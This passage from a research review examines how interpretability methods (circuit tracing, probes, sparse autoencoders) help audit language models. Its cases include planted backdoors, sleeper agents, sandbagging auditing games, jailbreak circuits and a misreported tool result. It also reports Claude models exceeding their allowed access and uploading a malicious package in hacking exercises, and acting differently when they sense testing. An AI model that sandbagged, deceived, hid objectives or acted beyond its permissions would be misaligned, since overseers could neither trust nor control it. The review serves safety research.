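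The graphs showed how this feature and several related ones affected particular answers. After writing a poem, the model often added an unrequested rhyme about having written it, a bias it had not been directly trained to show. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of this rhyme from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model urged users to call the emergency services in 42% of answers and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

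In the third example, the model was asked for the best soup ingredient and answered "Chocolate". The graph showed, as a list of features would not, that most of the support for that word bypassed the bias features. Training had apparently also taught the model to recommend chocolate without using those features. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

These experiments are good evidence that the objective contributed to the answers, but they don't test whether circuit analysis would have discovered the objective. An auditor who didn't already know about it might have noticed that a feature for reward-model biases was active in every chat, but she could have noticed that without tracing a circuit.

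### A direct test of circuit tracing

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared circuit tracing with simpler methods on 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, each trained to follow a hidden yes-or-no rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a request and decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might be to violate the policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. The researchers trained some models to explain their true rule, trained others to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and gave the rest no training in explaining themselves.

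In every condition, an AI agent saw the same ten decisions by a model and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. In most conditions, the agent also received one tool's output for those ten inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Evidence added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
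| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Its small losses are within the uncertainty of about two points on each figure, so they don't show harm either. RelP, which follows relevance backwards from the answer, helped in all three groups. Its developers designed it to find circuits, but here it only scored how much each input fact mattered. When a model explained itself truthfully, asking the model worked best.

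For models without explanation training, circuit tracing didn't help the agent identify the right facts either. Zhong and colleagues checked this separately from whether the agent guessed the right cut-offs, such as a risk score of 70 instead of 60. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones. The agent scored 60.2 with circuit tracing, 61.6 with no tool and 78.4 with RelP.

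They also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool gives about a new decision beyond what the agent can learn from the ten decisions and any explanation. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the behaviour already reveals the new decision, I is zero and no tool can help. So a team that solves an audit using both internals and behaviour may have succeeded entirely because of the behaviour.

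The agent in this test couldn't choose the inputs or intervene on the model, and Zhong and colleagues think circuit evidence may need to be presented better before an agent can use it. Agents that could intervene did better in Circuit Oracle, where graphs at least roughly matched other methods. Still, it isn't encouraging that circuit tracing didn't help with planted rules that were simple and governed every decision, because a deceptive mechanism might act on only one prompt in a million and be harder to find.

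### Circuits for jailbreaks and backdoors

In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-chat comply with harmful requests when an attacker adds a string of odd characters. They used 100 successful jailbreaks to find the circuit and 50 other prompts to test it. They removed a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges while the model produced its first token, then restored the circuit and let the model continue.

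| First token chosen by | Refused hacking requests | Refused other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | 30% |
| Model without circuit, found using one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Model without circuit, found using three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

This is circuit evidence, and the 80% refusal rate is well above the 30% from replacing the first token at random. Random replacement also caused refusals, so part of the effect comes from preventing the model from starting with "Sure". The experiment measured refusal rather than detection. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test ordinary prompts, so we don't know whether the altered model would refuse those too. They also didn't compare the circuit with a probe or a filter that looks for odd strings.

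*SafeSeek* (2026) presents a circuit method for planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. It found that removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B disabled a backdoor. Confirming this required the trigger, which an auditor might not have. Both studies suggest that circuits can help people remove a known flaw, but neither had auditors look for an unknown one.

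### Models that hide what they can do

Simpler methods can also fail badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind game in which auditors had to find models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. This behaviour, called sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look safe. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

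One team prepared five models for an audit and trained two of them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. One password was an unusual indentation in the list of tools. The team also gave some models strange but harmless habits to cause false alarms. The auditors had the weights, the test results and a weak model they knew to be honest. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but they couldn't use gradients, which ruled out fast circuit-discovery methods such as EAP. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models.

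| Model | What it was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would have got two or three right on average. In the first phase, they concluded that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Yew was a copy of the weak model they were using as an honest reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They found its mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. The scoring rules encouraged extreme probabilities, so the percentages they gave probably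 overstate their confidence.

Probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. The auditors told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks. But the probes also responded to double negatives, and the one for Oak didn't work. The auditors had no good way to correct for this and gave the probes little weight.

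Training worked better. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct answer was enough to restore its full ability, and the researchers later found that this would have exposed Oak too if the auditors had found time to try it. Fine-tuning also improved some honest models, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving that a model was sandbagging.

After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, already knowing which models were sandbagging. They found features related to errors, hedging and refusal in those models. But the strongest feature in the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging, during the same tests was about explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request. The researchers disagreed about whether these features would have helped the auditors. They didn't test any circuit method during or after the game.

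### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can play a blind auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

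In every condition, the auditor could chat with the model and had at most one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition. A run succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

With chat alone, the AI auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the model's activations, raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have.

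Internal evidence helped in some cases. In one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and sparse autoencoder features raised that to 8. Some of these features were for AI governance, which gave the auditor a subject to ask about. But the best black-box tools found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

The auditor also failed to use some good clues. On the model that cheated at programming, the features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench included no circuit tool, but an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes could easily cause the same difficulty, because the auditor would still have to think of the right hypothesis.

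### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Google DeepMind was disappointed with sparse autoencoders partly because of an experiment published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two kinds of probe for recognising harmful requests, one using autoencoder features and the other trained on the model's raw activations. They trained the probes on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others.

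The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about harmful intent. An attribution graph could have the same problem if the information an auditor needs ends up in an error node. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap on artificial data, where autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features.

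In the DeepMind study, sparse autoencoders were useful only for revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the probes could have used as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods, though neither study tested circuits.

### How good are probes for deception?

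Probes have also detected a planted flaw without being trained on examples of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a sleeper agent that behaves normally when the year is 2023 but dangerously when it is 2024. A simple probe predicted when the model was about to misbehave, although the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. None of the circuit studies here achieved as much. But the probe scores one input at a time, so it can detect the flaw only when the trigger appears, and it doesn't explain the mechanism.

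Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

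This probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini. It could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but it had no access to Gemini's internals. A method described as "internal" may thus rely on evidence from a model other than the one being audited.

How well a probe detects deception depends heavily on its training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes that had failed on unfamiliar writing styles reached an AUROC of about 0.98 once their training data covered more styles. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who say false things, and notes that many probes described as deception probes actually detect lies. Such a probe could miss a coding agent that misleads its user by not mentioning a failed test, without stating anything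 false.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these detection rates could be different for flaws that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. Two names in the code apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

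They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. The agent always had the transcript, and in some conditions it also had one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. All three kinds of tool had helped with planted flaws in earlier work, but none helped the agent here with either of the two models studied.

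The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not how they were connected. When the change did matter, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of claims. An attribution graph is supposed to provide this link, so circuits might do better. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test circuits. They also excluded activation patching, because an agent that could intervene could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

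The contrast suggests that planted flaws are easier than natural ones to find by reading activations. One plausible reason, given by Sheshadri and colleagues, is that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it. The grader-pleasing model had even been trained on documents describing its biases, so a feature had a clear concept to represent. But the comparison isn't exact, because the natural behaviours were mostly not hidden and much was already visible in the transcripts.

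Some planted flaws may instead be harder to find. Cedar's makers had trained it directly to imitate a weaker model, so it didn't need to reason about when to fail. A model that chose to sandbag might leave clues in its written reasoning, or represent its dishonesty more clearly, which would make it easier for a probe to detect. Taylor and colleagues consider this plausible, but they also think such a model might resist training, their most successful method.

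A miss on a planted flaw shows that a clean result can be wrong, but doesn't by itself show how often. AuditBench gives an idea of the range. The best black-box tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, while the average across tools on the hardest group was 22.2%. If there were no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of a flaw to about 1.5% at the 86.6% success rate, but only to about 8% at the 22.2% rate. The auditor doesn't know which group a real model resembles. AuditBench also doesn't show how often its auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

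There is no comparable range for circuit tracing. In Pando, adding its output to ten examples of a model's behaviour gave no measurable benefit over the examples alone. If the same were true in a real audit, a circuit graph that showed no flaw would add no reassurance when behavioural tests had also found none. A better estimate would require a blind trial in which auditors could intervene on the model, with a comparison group that had the same amount of time and the best black-box tools.

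## Explaining specific failures in models in use

An investigator who already has a bad answer can establish that the behaviour happened without a detection rate. She can rerun the prompt repeatedly, change a suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both investigated failures this way, but only some of their evidence from model internals comes from circuits. Explaining a failure also doesn't always show how to repair it.

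### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but the user had mentioned working the problem out by hand and getting 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755. A reader could easily mistake Claude's response for an independent check of the user's answer.

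The attribution graph for the 8 in "0.8" suggested that Claude had picked a value for the cosine that would lead to the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5 and for 4 / 5 = 0.8, which promoted "8". For comparison, the researchers traced a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out. In that graph, the answer came from computing the square root of 64, not from the user's suggestion.

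The two graphs make predictions that the researchers could test, partly by suppressing features and partly by editing the prompt.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the "say 8" or "4 / 5 = 0.8" features | Answers beginning with 8 become less likely | They did |
| Suppress the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features | The answer moves away from 0.8 | It did |
| Change the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem | Claude's working leads to the new suggestion | It consistently did |
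| Change the user's suggested answer to the square-root problem | Claude still gets the correct root | It always did, with some second-guessing |

The last two tests don't require looking inside the model, and they show that the user's suggestion determined the answer to the cosine problem. But a model that made up a cosine and then repeated the user's answer would give the same result. Suppressing the features for dividing by 5 shouldn't change the cosine in such a model, but it did in Claude. The internal experiments therefore show how Claude got from the suggestion to 0.8, which the prompts alone couldn't do.

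The graphs don't show why Claude used the suggestion, which is probably what a developer would most like to know. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints are responsible, but their graphs leave this out because they treat attention as fixed. The researchers also chose a somewhat artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find. An investigator without such a guess would find the same graph harder to read.

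In another version of the problem, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model seemed to be guessing. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about this finding because it rests on the absence of evidence in the graph. Claude might, for instance, have based its guess on the fact that cosines of random angles tend to be close to 1 or −1, using some computation that the graph missed. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, while only about 6% have one between −0.1 and 0.1.

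### Why a model didn't refuse, or didn't answer

In other cases, the problem was something Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to do. In one, a user asked it to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote a sentence of instructions before refusing. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it hadn't refused sooner.

Their graph suggested that Claude had assembled the word "bomb" letter by letter without recognising it before writing it. Even afterwards, the model had mostly failed to combine its active features for bombs and for requests for instructions into a request to make a bomb. The researchers tested this by switching on a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the answer. This activated features for harmful requests and could make Claude refuse immediately. Switching on other features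 for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to at most 6% at any strength tried.

The comparison makes the explanation more convincing, because strongly activating just any bomb-related feature wasn't enough. However, the researchers inserted the missing feature at an unusually high strength, so the result shows that recognising the request could have caused a refusal, but is weaker evidence that failing to recognise it was the whole reason for the delay.

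The graph was less reliable about why Claude finally refused at the start of a new sentence. Switching off the features for new sentences while attention was frozen mostly made the model refuse more directly. When attention could change, the same intervention made it continue with the instructions. The researchers concluded that the graph missed an important part of the mechanism, which ran through attention. Their explanation still suggested that asking the model to avoid punctuation would delay the refusal, and doing so did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

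A model can also withhold an answer it is able to give. In a preliminary note from August 2025, Anthropic traced what happened when a system prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, it replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without that instruction. The graph led from "preschool student" to young children, then to role-playing as a child, and finally to features for not knowing.

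A feature for difficult problems also contributed. It was also active when the system prompt described a graduate student, so it wasn't enough on its own to stop the model from answering. The feature was inactive when the model, in the preschool student persona, was asked for the square root of 25, and the model answered. Turning the feature up on that question made a refusal more likely. The failure apparently needed both the persona and a problem that seemed hard, which an investigator wouldn't learn by finding only one of the two features.

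Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar puzzle that is more obviously important for safety. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but chooses a wrong option if the user first suggests that they plan to use the answer to do harm. They propose investigating whether the model still represents the correct option when it gives the wrong one, and whether the behaviour is strategic. Finding that it does represent the correct option would be evidence that it isn't simply ignorant of the answer. But it could still be confused about which option to choose, so the investigator would then need to trace what stopped it from giving the correct one.

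### Choosing features by what they caused

Building a full graph is a lot of work if the investigator only wants to know which features to examine first. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a quicker method developed at OpenAI. It ranks sparse-autoencoder features by their estimated effect on a bad answer, without tracing the connections between them.

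Researchers at OpenAI had earlier compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. They selected the features whose activations had changed most, then steered the model with each one to see whether its behaviour changed. But fine-tuning can change many features that have nothing to do with the problem, and a feature that causes the bad behaviour might change only a little and so never be tested. The method also needs two closely related models, one with the problem and one without, and an investigator may have only one.

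The newer method uses a single model that sometimes behaves badly and sometimes well on the same prompt. For each kind of answer, it estimates how much a feature contributed:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activations change. The loss is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. The attribution estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were set to its average level. Researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the result for the good answer from the result for the bad one.

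This ranking can differ from the older one. Suppose two features were at their average levels before fine-tuning, and afterwards feature A is 5.0 above average and feature B is 0.5 above. A comparison of activations would rank A far ahead. But if A's gradient is −0.01 for both the good and the bad answer, its attribution is 0.05 for each, and the difference is zero. If B's gradient is −0.8 for the bad answer and 0.2 for the good one, its attributions are 0.4 and −0.1, and the difference is 0.5. B therefore ranks first, because it makes the bad answer more likely and the good one less likely.

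As in automated circuit discovery, using the gradient avoids a separate run for each feature. OpenAI's sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features. The gradient-based estimate can be poor if the gradient changes a lot between the feature's actual level and its average.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and become more broadly misaligned. They used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. In a separate test, they used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

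They checked the rankings by steering. Suppressing many of the selected features made the misaligned models behave better, and amplifying many of them made aligned models behave worse. In both tests, more features had these effects among those chosen by attribution than among the 100 chosen by comparing activations, and the average effect was larger for the attribution features. The suppression results are better evidence about cause than the amplification results.

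The same feature ranked first in both tests. It was most active on heated political commentary, and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it in aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Few people would have guessed that a feature linked to outrage could make a model validate a user's beliefs too readily.

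The method examines only one middle layer, so it can identify an important feature without showing what activated it or how it affected the answer. An attribution graph could add those steps to the explanation. The "provocative" label may also be too narrow, because the feature could represent something more general that political arguments and undesirable validation have in common.

### Attribution graphs in a release audit

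Anthropic also used attribution graphs in an audit before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a case similar to that of the coding agent that claims all its tests have passed. Claude called a tool to solve a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491.

Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Claude might have been deliberately misreporting the result. The graph suggested a less worrying cause, a conflict between the tool's output and an answer Claude had already worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool. When Claude reported the result, one mechanism used the tool's output and promoted a number ending in 92, while another used the earlier calculation and promoted one ending in 91, which Claude gave as the result.

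The deception features became active after Claude had written the corrected number, so they couldn't have caused it to do so. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle to the token after "491", and it described the assistant as trying to give a subtly wrong answer. Anthropic concluded that Claude had inserted its own answer without intending to deceive, and then recognised that the report was misleading.

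The graph was more useful here than a list of active features, which had suggested deliberate deception. The graph is evidence that an earlier calculation contributed to "491", but the further conclusion that no deceptive intention contributed depends on how much the graph left out. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the earlier calculation to see whether Claude would then give the tool's real result, which would have been a good test of the explanation.

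A second question is why Claude didn't correct its report, if it recognised that the report was misleading. An honest agent can make a mistake, but it should say so after noticing. The graph for "491" can't show why Claude didn't, so investigators would have to trace the tokens that followed, or insert a reminder of the tool's output and see whether Claude corrected itself.

Anthropic also drew a graph for a failure it calls "answer thrashing". During training, Claude repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, then wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again. Anthropic used the graph to trace "48" to a feature that promoted this number and was already active while Claude was reading the problem. An activation oracle also described 48 as the standard answer to a familiar problem, so Claude had apparently memorised it.

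The problem was labeled with the wrong answer in the training data, so training had rewarded Claude for writing 48. The graph, the activation oracle and the faulty label all support the same account, and together they are more convincing than any one of them alone. In this case, though, someone could have found the root cause without a graph by checking the label.

### Readings and steering tests

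Much of the internal evidence in system cards comes from simpler methods. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. Anthropic examined five such conversations and found that the model had represented the other language long before switching to it. In one, it had apparently inferred that the user was Russian from the style of a message about drinking vodka at three in the morning. This finding is a useful clue about the cause, but it doesn't show how the inference led to a reply in Russian.

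*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes readings on a larger scale, in which Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts where particular features were unusually active. In one transcript, a feature for guilt and shame was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. An investigator can use such a reading to decide which transcript to examine, but not to determine whether the feature affected the decision.

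Steering experiments change the model, so they can support a causal claim. In the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction associated with being tested made the model misbehave more often, so whatever this direction represented had helped keep the model's behaviour good during the test. The result doesn't identify the circuit that turned an awareness of being tested into better behaviour.

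Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Opus 4.6. Researchers computed several directions from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. For comparison, they also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Subtracting the direction for "testing rather than conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other directions had much smaller effects.

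In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero. This is mildly reassuring, but the steering hadn't removed all of the model's awareness of being tested. An activation oracle still found fairly frequent signs of this awareness in the blackmail scenario, even though the model had almost stopped mentioning it.

The increase in misuse also has two plausible explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it classifies a situation as a test, in which case it would be less safe in real use. Or assessing whether a request is genuine may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case the steering damaged a safeguard that would normally work. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict more cooperation with misuse after the direction is removed. To distinguish them, researchers would need to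 know what activates the direction in ordinary conversations and what it affects there, which a circuit might show.

### What caused the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* looks for the causes of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

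Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this as the likely reason for the attack, but now thinks it relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In the original transcript, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

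The investigators used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to look for unspoken doubts in the model about whether its environment was simulated. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the autoencoder descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

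Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. It doesn't list attribution graphs among its methods. The transcripts may have been too long for them, since Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions.

The stronger evidence about causes came from editing the text the model reads and rerunning the model. This follows the same logic as activation patching, but changes the text instead of an activation. At the point where Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, adding evidence that the environment was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, with or without the added evidence. Mistakenly believing it was in a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

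Only unambiguous evidence stopped the model from uploading the package as planned, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the upload instead. The researchers also reminded it to attack only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity made it more likely to keep going.

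Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to have a different problem. It identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the share of runs with any contact from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model apparently acted on the assumption that it had permission.

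These experiments establish which information changed the models' decisions, which is often what an investigator needs first, but they don't identify the features or attention heads responsible. They also work on a model whose weights she can't inspect, as long as she can edit its transcript and run it again. A circuit study would be worth adding to learn how the momentum worked, or why Mythos 5 kept going after it had acknowledged possible harm.

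### From a cause to a repair

The place where an investigation locates a problem in a model may not be the best place to repair it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers of a language model that seemed most important for recalling a fact. They then tried to overwrite the fact by editing different layers, and found that the patching results gave almost no guidance about which layer would be best to edit.

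The patching results can still be correct. Information passes through many layers, so an edit can override an answer somewhere other than where the model stored the original fact. The place that matters most for producing an answer may therefore not be the easiest place to change it. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited layer caused the original answer.

More recent work suggests that causal evidence can still help researchers choose what to change. In the OpenAI tests, features chosen for their estimated effect on bad answers worked better for steering than features chosen because their activations had changed. Anthropic similarly found that, among features that looked alike, connections to later features helped predict which one would change the answer. However, these experiments changed features while the model was running, whereas Hase and colleagues changed the weights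 to replace a fact permanently.

Steering can be a useful test even when it would make a poor repair. A developer who permanently suppressed the "provocative" feature might reduce both misalignment and undesirable validation, but might also make the model worse at writing or analysing political arguments, where the feature is normally active. She would need to test the repaired model on ordinary tasks and on the prompts that had triggered the failure. She would also need to try new prompts of the same kind, in case the model could produce the same behaviour another way.

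Sometimes the explanation points to a repair outside the model. For answer thrashing, the obvious step is to correct the label that rewarded the wrong answer and retrain the model, rather than suppress the feature for 48. The graph can help investigators decide where to look, even though they shouldn't change the part it identifies. Likewise, the finding about Opus 4.7 suggests giving a model clearer instructions about which systems it may attack and training it to check when it isn't sure.

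Developers can also improve a model without locating the precise cause of a failure. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced such reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

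That is a large improvement, although Anthropic can't be sure that the extra environments caused it. A rate of 30% is still high for an action that could harm real people. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. They might act differently on the real internet.
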